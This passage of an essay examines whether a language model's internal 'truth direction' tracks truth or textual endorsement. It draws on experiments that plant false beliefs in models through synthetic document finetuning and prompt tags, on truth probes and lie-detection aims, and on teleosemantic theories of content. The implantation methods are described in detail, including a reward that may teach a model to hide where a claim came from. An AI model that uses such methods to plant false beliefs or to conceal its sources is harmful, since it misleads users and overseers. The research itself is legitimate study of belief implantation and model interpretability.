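For each claim, the researchers described a world in which it was true, including supporting evidence and consequences. They had a language model write 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The documents averaged about 500 tokens, for a total of roughly 20 million. The researchers mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on both, usually implanting one claim at a time. They call this method synthetic document finetuning.

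*Believe It or Not* compared document training with two other methods, prompting and direct editing. Prompting used the most effective of 20 persuasive system prompts that another model wrote for each claim. Direct editing used AlphaEdit, which changes a layer's weights so that the model associates a subject with a new object. Direct editing did badly overall. Both prompting and document training led models to use the false claims when they reasoned about related matters, but the prompted models often gave the claims up when challenged. It is less clear whether implanted claims also guide action. They did in *Believe It or Not*, but *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* found no such effect on downstream tasks.

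To see what happened inside the model, the researchers trained probes at layer 35 on 200 true and false statements, unrelated to the implanted claims, about which category a company, plant, artist or other entity belongs to. They then turned multiple-choice questions into pairs of statements, one matching the implanted claim and one matching the facts. They counted a success when the probe classified the first as true and the second as false.

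Prompting and document training both had high success rates for most claims, but not for the most egregious ones. The probes therefore reversed their classifications of claims such as the one about Roman concrete, although the facts about Roman concrete had not changed. The more moderate result on chat transcripts is hard to interpret because the probes often scored the false version higher there even in the unmodified model.

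The researchers then looked for a direction that still separated true from false claims despite the new documents. They trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on synthetic documents asserting 20 false and 20 true claims, and added 20 topics that they had not implanted. They fitted linear probes at layer 15 to separate truth from falsehood on 59 of the 60 topics and tested them on the one left out. These "adversarial" probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but failed on all the false claims about events after the training data ended and on three of the five about earlier events.

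These probes might have caught falsehoods even if the model had kept no record of the truth about them. The researchers found that an adversarial probe relied partly on how normal or expected a statement seemed. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, so the probe may have detected how the documents presented the claims. The researchers included true claims implanted in the same way to prevent such shortcuts, but this may not have removed them all.

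In the exception for egregious claims, the feature's resistance to 40,000 documents seems to come from the rest of the training text, as the endorsement reading would predict. Falsity alone doesn't explain it, because the claim about Roman concrete is just as false as the claim about gravity. They differ in how much earlier text contradicts them. The inverse square law appears throughout physics and astronomy, while few documents discuss whether Roman concrete absorbs methane. The researchers also found that the probability the unmodified model gave to the false answer predicted how well document training would work, with r² (the share of variation explained) near 0.6 on most of their measures of belief.

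### What kind of text matters

Several variations on the experiment show which properties of the documents affected what the model believed. They measured the model's answers, not the output of a truth probe, so they are only indirect evidence about the truth direction. Revising the documents to agree more closely with the false story made the model believe it more, while making them more realistic had much less effect. Attributing the claims to well-known experts and institutions, to invented ones or to nobody made no clear difference. This is evidence against the idea that the model gives special weight to what informed people believe, at least as far as names and affiliations indicate who is informed.

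Labelling the documents as false reduced the models' belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on their belief in more plausible ones. The researchers put a notice at the top of each document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. They also tried a version that listed which parts were false, with similar results. When asked directly, the models easily recognised that the documents were false. The researchers did prevent belief when they trained a model on conversations whose system prompt described the claims as false and told it to pretend that they were true. Without the prompt, the model no longer asserted the claims.

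These results fit poorly with textual endorsement as well as with truth, because a document that begins by calling its contents false does not, as a whole, endorse them. A cruder property, such as how often a claim appears in confident prose, would fit better. But repetition alone can't explain the results, because models treat familiar fiction differently from fact. *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) compared true and false statements in 16 models with statements about well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean". It also included statements about invented places, such as a city called Norminsk, that should not have appeared in any training text.

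The activations for the unfamiliar, invented statements lay close to those for factual ones. When the researchers relabelled the invented statements as true and retrained their probe, it rejected up to 32.7% of the true statements it had previously accepted. Relabelling the fictional statements caused far fewer such reversals, and their activations were more distinct from those for factual statements. Frequent repetition is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a statement's activations to resemble those for factual statements. Because the experiment retrains the probe, it shows how statements are arranged in activation space, but not what a fixed truth direction responds to.

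The effects of document training also differ between models. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that training a model with 3 billion parameters changed related beliefs in the expected direction, but also changed control beliefs that should have stayed the same. Training a model with 8 billion parameters preserved the control beliefs better, but did not always change related beliefs to match the new claim.

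### Facts placed in the prompt

Training a model separately on every false claim is expensive, so Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train a single model to believe any claim placed inside a special tag in its prompt. They trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about many false claims, putting each document's claim in the tag before it. They then tagged claims the model had never seen and measured how often it acted on them without mentioning the prompt. On simple questions, the original model did this 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000.

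They also looked for signs that the model internally rejected the claims. Using a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in the middle layers into the words they make the model more likely to produce, they measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" came up. The original model would not go along with the claim by itself, so they had it process answers written by the trained model. In the original model, these words came up much more when the prompt contained a false claim than when it contained none. In the trained model, they came up about as strongly for a false claim in the tag as for a true one.

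Claims about events after the training data ended were an exception. The model acted on them less often than models trained on documents about the specific claim, and it tended to attribute them to the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger suggest this is because the model had no earlier knowledge of the events. They also rewarded the model for acting on a claim without mentioning the tag, which raised the success rate further, but they warn that this may only have taught it not to mention the source.

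*Believe It or Not* found that prompting alone could reverse a truth probe's classifications, whereas in Sutradhar and Roger's original model a false claim in the prompt still brought up words for falsity. The studies used different models and measures, so the results don't contradict each other. But a probe's direction and the activations that promote the word "false" may be different representations, and each might need its own account of content.

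The tag also makes it hard to say when Dretske's learning period ends. After this training, internal signs of acceptance covary with what is in the tag, whether or not it is true. If the extra training counts as part of the learning period, it may have changed what those internal states represent. If it doesn't count, the tag misleads the model, but someone who holds a covariation theory then has to explain why learning had already ended.

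### Changing the world and leaving the text alone

The opposite case arises without an experiment, because the world keeps changing after a model's training ends. Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria fell in December 2024, after Llama 3.3's training data ended. When *Believe It or Not* tested the unmodified model on events from this period, its answers often favoured the false versions, in which the events had not happened. The researchers chose surprising events, so the false versions seemed more likely. The model also declined to answer about half of the open questions on these events, and the scores exclude those questions.

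Before that December, the sentence "Assad is the president of Syria" was true. It then became false, but nothing in the model's weights changed. If its prompt does not mention the news, the model computes the same activation as before. We can write this as

P(F | T, W) = P(F | T),

where F is the state of the feature, T is all the text that has reached the model, including the prompt, and W is the state of the world. Once we know the text, learning more about the world does not help us predict the feature.

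The direction is now wrong about Assad if it stands for truth at the time of use, but still right if it stands for textual endorsement. It could also stand for truth at the time of training, as an old photograph of a harbour shows the harbour as it was. It would then be right about Assad but wrong about the Great Wall, which was never visible from the Moon. Under a causal theory, the choice between truth at the time of use and truth at the time of training depends on whether the relevant cause is the kind of fact that shaped the text or the particular facts at the time of training. Dretske's learning period fixes which property matters but leaves open whether a present-tense sentence refers to the date of training or the date of use.

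### When a misled instrument still measures its quantity

These cases do not show that the direction stands for something about text. A thermometer hanging in the sun reads too high, but it is still measuring the air temperature, though inaccurately. The equation above also holds for the thermometer if we replace the text with the temperature of the bulb, because once we know the bulb's temperature, the air temperature does not help us predict the reading. If that were enough to make the bulb the thing measured, no thermometer could measure the temperature of a room.

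The 40,000 documents could be misleading the model in the same way. *Layer of Truth* studies how repeated misinformation affects models in continued training, and compares this with the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe what they hear repeatedly. These people have false beliefs about the world, not only about what they have heard, much as Luke still had a false belief about Peano when the only sentence he had read misled him.

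This defence is a good reply to the claim that a direction can't represent truth if it follows false text, but it gives no reason to think that the direction does represent truth. We can call a thermometer's high reading in sunlight an error because we already know what the thermometer is for. We have no such knowledge about a truth direction, so someone could equally say that it measures textual endorsement, and that it makes an error whenever it marks the lightning statement as true despite the proverb.

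A causal theory must specify the conditions under which a cause determines content, without assuming the answer. Those conditions must come from facts about the model or its training, and they must classify the cases where truth and endorsement differ as normal or abnormal. We can't use "when the text is accurate" as the condition. Truth and endorsement coincide in accurate text, so we couldn't use it to determine which of the two the direction represents. We would also have chosen that condition only because we had already decided that false text was interference.

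If several sources carry information about the same facts but go wrong in different ways, a feature that combines them may stay close to the truth when one source fails. To test this, researchers could implant a false answer to a multiplication problem and see whether the feature returned to the correct answer once the model worked through the steps. They could also give a model a camera or the results of real measurements, so that text was no longer its only source of information about the world. A feature that followed the facts through all of these changes would be harder to explain as a response to text alone.

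The existing evidence on correction is discouraging. *Believe It or Not* asked Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, to think critically about implanted claims for up to 1,200 tokens. Its answers changed very little, and it switched between accepting and rejecting a claim in at most about 10% of cases. When it did switch, it usually moved towards the truth on egregious claims but towards the falsehood on more plausible ones. However, the implanted training was still in place, so the cause of the error was still present while the model reasoned. The study also measured the model's answers, not its truth direction.

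Researchers could also test how the feature forms by training models from the start on consistent but mostly false text and comparing them with models trained on ordinary text. If an equally strong direction formed and responded to whatever the text endorsed, it could depend on endorsement without any link with truth. If it formed only when most of the text was true, perhaps because true statements fit together in ways that are hard to imitate with false ones, then its response to the occasional myth would depend on its response to truths. Fodor's asymmetry would then favour truth over at least some of the other candidates for what the feature refers to. *Believe It or Not* does not settle this, because it added false documents to a model that had already learned from ordinary text.

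Regardless of what these experiments found, a causal theory would still have to explain why the conditions in which a feature formed determine what later counts as an error. One common explanation appeals to the function the feature was selected for.

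## What training selected a truth feature for

According to teleosemantics, a state represents a condition if evolution, learning or training kept the state because it carried information about that condition. A trait's selected function is the effect that selection kept it for. Hearts pump blood and also make a noise, but selection kept them because they pumped, so pumping is their function. A damaged heart that cannot pump still has this function but fails to perform it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that these theories use such functions to set the standard for correct representation. If this approach works for a truth direction, training history determines which activations are errors, and nobody has to decide beforehand that false text counts as interference.

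Processes other than natural selection can also give something a function. Ruth Millikan allows functions that come from the spread of cultural practices, and David Papineau allows functions that come from learning. Justin Garson argues that a process can create functions just by keeping some things and discarding others, even if nothing reproduces. A trait can also lose its function. Selection once favoured the forelimbs of a penguin's ancestors for flight, but flippers don't have the function of flying, so some philosophers count only recent selection. Developers put language models through several kinds of training in turn, so the reason a direction first formed may differ from the reason it remains.

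### The frog

Millikan treats every representation as a message from a producer to one or more consumers. A beaver that notices danger slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive when they hear the splash. Diving helped earlier beavers when there was danger and wasted their energy when there was not, so the splash represents danger at that place and time. On Millikan's account, many splashes may be false alarms, because splashes only had to coincide with danger often enough for diving to help beavers overall. Dretske's standard for carrying information, by contrast, allows no exceptions.

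Producers and consumers can also be parts of one animal. *Living with semantic indeterminacy* (Bergman 2024) gives an idealised version of a well-known example. A dark speck crosses a frog's field of vision and casts an image on its retina. The frog's nervous system responds with a state, X, that varies with the speck's position and speed. X makes the frog turn its head and shoot out its tongue. The frog swallows the speck, which is an insect, and the meal makes the frog more likely to survive and breed. Frogs have this mechanism because the same sequence helped their ancestors.

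Millikan asks what conditions the consumer of X, the frog's prey-catching system, needed to do its job. That system feeds the frog only if there is food in front of the frog, so on her theory X represents frog food. Karen Neander asks what the producer of X, the frog's visual system, was selected to respond to. The visual system cannot detect whether a speck is nutritious, and selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that no frog had, so on Neander's theory X represents something small, dark and moving. Both theories allow for error, but they disagree about when it occurs.

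| Event | If X represents frog food | If X represents something small, dark and moving |
|---|---|---|
| The frog snaps at a fly | correct | correct |
| The frog snaps at a passing airgun pellet | mistaken | correct |
| A brain-damaged frog snaps at an experimenter's hand | mistaken | mistaken |

Nicholas Shea's theory does not need separate producers and consumers, which suits a neural network, where most layers both read and write the same activations. Shea looks for an outcome that a system produces across a range of inputs and conditions. Evolution, learning or the system's own survival must have stabilised this outcome, and the system must produce it by using relations between its internal components and the environment. A component might carry information about something outside the system, or the relations among several components might mirror relations among things outside it. Otherwise,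 Shea assigns content much as Millikan does.

### When the history fits several contents

The speck's appearance and its food value both helped keep the frog's mechanism in place, so history alone does not determine which one the mechanism represents. Fodor sharpened the difficulty by supposing that, where the frog lives, all flies, and only flies, are small, dark moving things. Snapping at either would then have been equally useful, and the frog's past would include no case of one without the other.

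Dretske described a similar case in ocean bacteria. Some contain tiny magnets that guide them down to low-oxygen sediment, where they thrive. A bar magnet held above them can draw them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. This is a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate low-oxygen sediment, but not if it is to indicate magnetic north. The bacteria can find the sediment only by following the magnetic field, so selection for finding the sediment was also selection for following the field. A model trained only on text is in the same position, since it can respond to facts only by responding to text.

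Neander answers that selection favoured responding to the light from an object as a means of responding to the object, not the other way round. X is therefore about something in front of the frog, not about light. To apply this test to a truth direction, we would ask whether training favoured responding to text as a means of responding to the facts, or responding to the facts as a means of predicting text.

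Stranger contents also fit every past success of the frog's mechanism, such as Bergman's example "an insect before a certain future date, or a pellet after it". Bergman excludes such contents by requiring that present cases resemble past ones in a natural way, much as Lewis excluded "grue" as a referent. This requirement does not decide between specks and insects, since both resemblances are natural, so Bergman proposes to accept the remaining indeterminacy. X would then have several contents, each with its own standard of correctness, and a frog that snapped at a pellet would meet one standard and fail another.

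That result may be acceptable for frogs, but it isn't enough for building a lie detector, because truth and textual endorsement differ in exactly the cases where the detector would be useful. Textual endorsement is like the speck, in that the network can respond to it directly. Truth is like the food only if it was what made responding to the text worthwhile, which depends on what training rewarded.

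### Gradient descent as selection

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it. Its loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability it gave that token. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change with each weight and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss. This process counts as selection on Garson's broad definition because it strengthens whatever lowers the loss and weakens whatever raises it, even though nothing reproduces and no population of networks competes.

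We can estimate how much a truth direction contributes by ablating it. Let L(x) be the model's loss on a training passage x, and let L₀(x) be its loss on the same passage after we remove the component along the direction. The average rise over N training passages is

C = (1/N) Σ Δ(x), where Δ(x) = L₀(x) − L(x).

To see how C relates to gradient descent, imagine a dial s that sets the strength of the component, from 0 when it is absent to 1 at its normal strength. If L(s) is the average loss at each setting, then

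C = L(0) − L(1) = −∫₀¹ (dL/ds) ds.

Gradient descent strengthens the component wherever dL/ds is negative, so C adds up the pressure to strengthen it between absence and full strength. C only approximates the real history, because the rest of the network was changing while the component grew. It measures the pressure that keeps the direction in place now, so it is closest to the view that only recent selection counts.

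C does not mention truth or any other content. To connect it with a candidate content P, we can give P credit for the passages in which the direction's mark was correct if it stands for P:

C(P) = (1/N) Σ Δ(x), summed over the passages x where the mark agrees with P.

If truth and a rival content agree on every statement in the training data, the two sums run over the same passages and must be equal. No further measurement on those data could distinguish the two contents.

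Suppose instead that they differ occasionally. Each of 1,000 training passages contains one statement, followed by more text:

- In 970 passages, truth and textual endorsement agree, the direction marks the statement accordingly, and ablation raises the loss by 0.10.
- In 20 passages, the author repeats the Great Wall myth and builds on it. The direction marks the statement as true, which helps to predict what follows, so ablation again raises the loss by 0.10.
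- In 10 passages, the author goes on to debunk the myth. The same mark now makes prediction worse, so ablation lowers the loss by 0.10.

| Candidate content | Passages where the mark agrees | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | the 970 ordinary passages | 97/1,000 = 0.097 |
| Textual endorsement | all 1,000 | (97 + 2 − 1)/1,000 = 0.098 |
| Falsehood (the inverted interpretation) | the 30 Great Wall passages | (2 − 1)/1,000 = 0.001 |

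Selection therefore gives a good reason to reject the inverted interpretation, on which the direction helped in 970 passages despite being wrong in all of them. Like the causal filter, this argument assumes that the words in the training text have their ordinary meanings.

Tracking truth and tracking textual endorsement lower the average loss by almost the same amount, but the small difference is systematic. A direction that marked the Great Wall statement as false in all 30 passages would have lowered it by only 0.096. Most text about the Wall in this example repeats the myth, and the model is trained to predict that text, so pretraining favours the direction that matches what the text endorses. A more flexible direction could do better than either by distinguishing authors who would repeat the myth from those who would debunk it.

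### How a truth encoding forms

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, studied a setting in which a model can lower its loss by recognising reliable text. They hypothesise that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones. If so, a model that detects one false claim can assign a higher probability to other false claims nearby.

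Their evidence for this clustering in real text is weak. In 2,913 news articles, annotators labelled 2.09% of event mentions as certainly false, and two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, not whether the article's assertions are true. If an article correctly reports that a minister did not resign, the resignation is labelled false.

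Their toy model shows more clearly what a truth feature could be for. Each training example has four tokens, such as "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo": a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, the researchers draw both at random from all the attributes. A model that has memorised the correct attributes can use the first pair to estimate how likely the second subject's memorised attribute is to come next.

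The value of this judgement is easy to calculate when A is large. A model that ignores the first pair gives the correct second attribute a probability of about ρ and spreads the remaining 1 − ρ over the others.

| Example | Loss without the judgement | Loss with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (probability ρ) | −log ρ | 0 | −log ρ |
| Random (probability 1 − ρ) | log \|A\| − log(1 − ρ) | log \|A\| | −log(1 − ρ) |

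The average saving is therefore

−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ),

which is the binary entropy of ρ. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 bit when half the examples are correct, about 0.08 bits when 99% are, and zero when all of them are. In this idealised case it is also the rise in loss, on that last token, that we would see if we ablated the judgement and nothing else.

The simplest version of the network detects whether an attribute is correct by comparing it with the one stored for that subject. Given "France, Paris", it adds a signal for the attribute stored for France and subtracts a signal for Paris. If the two attributes match, the signals largely cancel and leave a shorter activation. Layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a fixed length, then enlarges what remains, including the prediction for Japan. If the first attribute was wrong, nothing cancels and the prediction for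 Japan is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that, in this network, no linear boundary separates true from false examples before normalisation, but one does afterwards.

They also trained networks in which every weight could change. With 512 subjects and 99% of examples correct, a one-layer network memorised the attributes within about 1,000 batches. A linear truth encoding appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, and around the same time the network became less confident after false statements. Small transformers trained on pairs of English sentences went through the same two stages.

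When every training example was true, the fully trained networks developed no truth encoding, as we would expect if training selects the encoding because it reduces loss. But the simplified network, whose attention the researchers had fixed, separated true from false examples even when it had been trained only on true ones. In that network, the encoding was a by-product of how it stored facts. A teleosemantic theory would not count this encoding as representing truth, because detecting falsehoods had never helped the network.

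Ravfogel and colleagues looked for the same pattern in two larger models. In Llama3-8B, a statement's correct ending was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Steering along the direction from false to true at layer 11 tended to raise the probability of the correct ending, even after false sentences, so later layers seem to use the information this direction encodes. In Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published copies saved throughout training, they measured how often the model completed a factual statement correctly and how well a probe could classify the surrounding statements as true or false.

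| Training step | Correct completions | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.587 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.754 |
| 60,000 | 77.2% | 0.802 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.831 |

The truth encoding grew as the model gained knowledge, rather than appearing suddenly afterwards. The researchers found no sign that normalisation produced the encoding in Pythia, and they present their mechanism as one of several possible ones.

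The toy model suggests that the feature's function is to signal whether the current text agrees with the stored facts, so that later layers can adjust how much they rely on those facts. The stored fact is the attribute that appears most often with a subject, and Ravfogel and colleagues say that "truth" in their setting means this frequent attribute. If every author in the toy world believed the same myth about every subject, the training sequences and the resulting network would be the same as if those myths were true. The toy world's false attributes are random, so no falsehood becomes popular. In real text, many people repeat the same mistake about the Great Wall, and a network that worked like the toy model would store the mistake and mark it as true.

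### What pretraining lets a model represent

Several philosophers have applied teleosemantics to language models, and they disagree about whether pretraining makes internal states represent the world. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), concludes that the features of pretrained models represent co-occurrence statistics, which describe how often words appear together. In *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, Mallory reaches a similar conclusion about a simpler system. He argues that a word embedding, a list of numbers that stands for a word, describes the contexts in which the word appears. On this account, the embedding of "cat" describes how people use "cat", not cats themselves. Mallory also thinks that embeddings direct as well as describe, as a beaver's splash both signals danger and prompts a dive. Umeå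 University's announcement of a talk on the same project identifies the algorithm as Word2Vec, which has no attention and no later fine-tuning. Mallory's conclusion may therefore not extend to the middle layers of a large model, where truth directions are clearest.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model can represent the world without a camera or a body. They set two conditions. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, perhaps through a long causal chain, and selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. They think text satisfies the first condition because people who live in the world wrote it. They are more tentative about whether text prediction alone can satisfy the second. Their best example is a network trained only to predict legal moves in a board game, which can develop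 internal states that encode the positions of the pieces and affect its predictions. Tracking the board helps the network predict moves, so training that selects for prediction also selects for tracking the board.

Other authors defend the same possibility with different arguments. Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models represent the world, according to several leading theories of representation. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) argues that text-trained models may represent real things, but that their internal states must do more than mirror the structure of a real domain to do so.

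Pretraining rewards only prediction, but this does not refute Coelho Mollo and Millière. Natural selection rewards only survival and reproduction, and nobody concludes that a state in a frog's brain represents its future offspring. The question is whether we need to mention the world to explain how a state helped prediction. In a board game we do, because the rules and the positions of the pieces determine which moves people write down. Arithmetic is similar, because people make different mistakes in sums, so the best way to predict a written answer is usually to work it out. In Neander's terms, pretraining favoured responding to such facts as a means of predicting text. But marking "the Great Wall is visible from the Moon" as true lowered the loss because the myth is popular, and the actual view from the Moon plays no part in that explanation. A truth direction that covers all these subjects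 could therefore have been selected for tracking truth in arithmetic and textual endorsement in popular history.

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest another possibility, that a model's states may have "alien" contents that match no human concept. "Agrees with what the network has stored" might be one. It differs slightly from truth, and also from endorsement, since a network may fail to memorise a claim that most authors accept.

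### Raters and answer keys

Coelho Mollo and Millière rest their main case on fine-tuning, the further training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In one common method, human raters judge the model's answers, and reinforcement learning makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Raters are supposed to reward accuracy, among other things. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that internal states that help produce true answers persist through this training because of the information they carry, and so acquire the function of carrying information about the world.

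Whether this gives a truth direction the content "true" depends partly on the dispute about the frog. If raters reliably reward true answers, the layers that use the direction succeed only when the statement is true, which favours the content "true" on Millikan's theory. On Neander's theory, the content depends on what the direction can respond to, and it still responds only through text. In a story by Paul Pietroski, creatures called kimu evolve a liking for red that leads them up a hill each morning, away from predators in the valley that they have never learned to recognise. Millikan accepts that the state red produces in them represents the absence of predators. Pietroski objects that a red flag among the predators would attract the kimu. Similarly, a truth direction with this kind of content would represent truth even though a popular myth could activate it.

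Raters can reward only what they believe to be true. If a rater believes the Great Wall myth, training favours repeating it. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* therefore concludes that fine-tuning redirects a model's representations towards the beliefs people express in text and ratings. The paper holds that this does not make the model incompetent, because a system can understand a subject without its internal states being directed at the world.

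Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that fine-tuning only borrows its connection with the world. A frog whose fly detector misfires goes hungry, so it suffers the consequences of its own errors. A language model's raters have contact with the world, but the model receives only a number rating its text. Cojocariu gives the example of settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars. The model keeps recommending a step outside for fresh air, even though the settlers' own language soon adapts to the planet.

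The borrowing does not seem to be a problem in itself. Training can give a dog's alert the function of indicating explosives, even though the handler decides when to reward the dog and the dog may never be hurt by an explosion. The Mars example also does not show that the model's states lack content. A frog moved to a laboratory full of pellets would go on snapping too, and on Millikan's theory it would be making mistakes. Cojocariu's stronger point is that the dog can smell explosives for itself, whereas the model has access only to what people have written. If the handler had hidden packages that only looked like explosives, training would have favoured alerts that matched what the handler believed was in them.

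Developers can also train a model without raters by rewarding answers that a computer can check, such as the result of a calculation or a program that passes tests. This is the most promising kind of training for a truth reading. If a model multiplies two long numbers that nobody has multiplied before, no text endorses the product and no rater has an opinion about it, but the checker can still compute it, so the reward depends on an arithmetical fact. For most other subjects, the checker compares the answer with a key that a person wrote.

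| Training signal | Favoured verdict on the Great Wall statement | Content it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Next token of ordinary text | usually "true" | textual endorsement |
| Rater who believes the myth | "true" | what the rater believes |
| Rater who has looked it up | "false" | truth, or what informed people believe |
| Answer key | whatever the key contains | truth if the key is right, agreement with the key in any case |

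Even with a good checker, "true" and "what the checker accepts" agree on every training problem, so they score the same. They would differ only on problems where the checker made a mistake.

It is also unclear how much later training changes the function of a direction that pretraining produced. Reinforcement learning might strengthen the direction, leave it unchanged or create a new feature alongside it. Researchers could ablate the direction at the start and end of this stage and measure how much reward falls, comparing problems where the correct answer is unpopular with problems where it is popular. If the direction increased reward mainly by helping the model avoid popular mistakes, its recent history would support the view that it was selected for tracking truth rather than textual endorsement.

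### Functions that come from use

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, proposes to replace training history with present use. AI systems are artefacts, and people give artefacts functions by designing, deploying or using them for a purpose. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, then answering them is its function, whatever task it was trained on. The function of a component in the chatbot is what it contributes to that purpose.

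Engineers usually do not know what a network's components do, and the philosopher C. Hurshman has argued that they therefore cannot give those components functions. The abstract gives Roman marine concrete as a counterexample. The Romans wanted concrete that would survive in seawater, and certain minerals made it durable by forming plate-like structures that resist fractures. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but forming them was still the minerals' function, because that is how the minerals served the Romans' purpose.

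The proposal allows for error, since a component can fail to carry the information it should. It also suits researchers who study networks to predict failures in the tasks people now use them for. Under this proposal, a direction's content can change without any change in the network. The same direction might stand for truth in a fact-checking service and for textual endorsement in a tool for studying popular beliefs.

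A user's purpose does not remove the indeterminacy, however. Suppose a company deploys a model to give true answers, and the truth direction helps it to do so. The direction might help by carrying information about truth, or about textual endorsement, which usually leads to the same answer. The minerals had a definite function because forming plates was a definite part of how they worked, but how the truth direction works is what is in dispute. Given the company's purpose, a wrong answer about the Great Wall is a failure of the chatbot, but the chatbot could have failed because a truth signal malfunctioned or because it used an endorsement signal that worked correctly.

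### Identical networks with different histories

If history determines content, two physically identical systems can differ in what they represent. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact replica of himself that forms by accident and behaves as he would. Nothing selected the parts of Swampman's brain for anything, so on standard teleosemantic theories its brain states have no content, which many people find hard to believe.

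An ordinary copy of a language model exists because the original was trained, so it can inherit the original's functions and is not a Swampman. A Swampman would be a file of random numbers that happened to match a trained model's weights. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights takes up 128 billion bits, so the chance of a random match is one in 2 to the power of 128 billion.

The toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues suggests a less far-fetched version. Suppose one network trains on four-token sequences that travellers wrote about real countries, and another trains on identical sequences that a novelist invented. If both start from the same weights and see the sequences in the same order, they end up with the same weights. Every probe, steering experiment and ablation then gives the same result in both. The truth direction also reduced the loss by the same amount in both networks at every step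 of training.

A teleosemanticist could say that both directions have the function of tracking agreement with the training text, and so have the same content. A teleosemanticist who wants to say that the travellers' network represents truth about real countries and the novelist's does not must count the causes of the text as part of what explains the selection. Coelho Mollo and Millière's informational condition does this. The two contents would then differ only because of where the text came from, and no experiment on the weights could reveal the difference.

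Millikan and Neander accept this kind of result. They argue that representing is a historical category, like being someone's offspring, and that intuitions about Swampman are wrong. Papineau replies that teleosemantics describes what representation is in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, others avoid the problem by using functions that depend little or not at all on history. Bence Nanay, for example, ties a trait's function to what would contribute to the organism's fitness. Deployment functions also avoid the problem, since two identical networks used for the same job would have the same functions.

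A lie detector built on either of the two networks would give the same verdicts and make the same mistakes. Training records are still useful evidence, because a researcher who knows what training rewarded can guess how a direction will classify untested statements. But once the weights and the input are fixed, the history makes no further difference to what the network will do.

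## What interventions inside a network leave undetermined

Researchers can test what a network does with an internal state by setting a direction to a chosen value, letting the later layers run as usual, and comparing the output with that of an ordinary run. If the output changes, the network uses the state, which a probe's accuracy alone cannot show. A short proof shows that no number of these experiments can reveal what the state represents unless we already know what some other part of the network represents.

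### What the results record

Let V be an internal variable, such as an activation's position along a truth direction, and let f(x, v) be the output when the network runs on input x with V set to v. A complete set of interventions on V gives the value of f for every x and v. These results contain inputs, settings and outputs, but no term for anything V might refer to, so we have to add an interpretation I that assigns a different content I(v) to each value v.

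With an interpretation, we can restate the results as a law about contents. Let g(x, c) be the output that this law predicts for input x when V has the content c:

g(x, c) = f(x, I⁻¹(c)).

Now let π be any permutation of the contents, and let I′(v) = π(I(v)) be the permuted interpretation. Its law is

g′(x, c) = f(x, I′⁻¹(c)) = g(x, π⁻¹(c)).

For every input x and setting v, the new law predicts

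g′(x, I′(v)) = g(x, π⁻¹(π(I(v)))) = g(x, I(v)) = f(x, v).

Both interpretations therefore predict the correct output for every intervention. Further experiments cannot distinguish between them, because each new result is another value of f. If V stands for a list of variables, the proof also covers interventions on several of them at once.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove a more general theorem in *Causal Abstraction* (2025). If we translate a causal model's variables one-to-one into new variables and adjust its mechanisms to match, every intervention on the new model corresponds to an operation on the old one with the same result. They use the theorem to change coordinates, for example by rotating a network's activations, but the algebra is the same if the translation changes what the variables represent. Unlike the "just more theory" argument, this one doesn't reinterpret the word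 "causes". The researcher may know exactly what causes what inside the network and still be unable to tell the two interpretations apart.

### Three cases

Suppose a model is asked whether a statement is true. It answers "Yes" when an internal variable V is + and "No" when V is −. Its answers follow what most text says.

| Statement | True? | Textually endorsed? | Ordinary V | Ordinary answer | Answer with V set to + | Answer with V set to − |
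|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | yes | yes | + | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rome | no | no | − | No | Yes | No |
| Great Wall | no | yes | + | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lightning | yes | no | − | No | Yes | No |

First, we could reinterpret everything, including the model's inputs and outputs. Each statement would mean its own negation, the answer "Yes" would mean no, and + would mean "false". When the model reads "Paris is in France", it would receive the false claim that Paris is not in France, mark it as false and deny it. This reading fits each row as well as the ordinary one does, with or without an intervention, so the experiments exclude neither reading.

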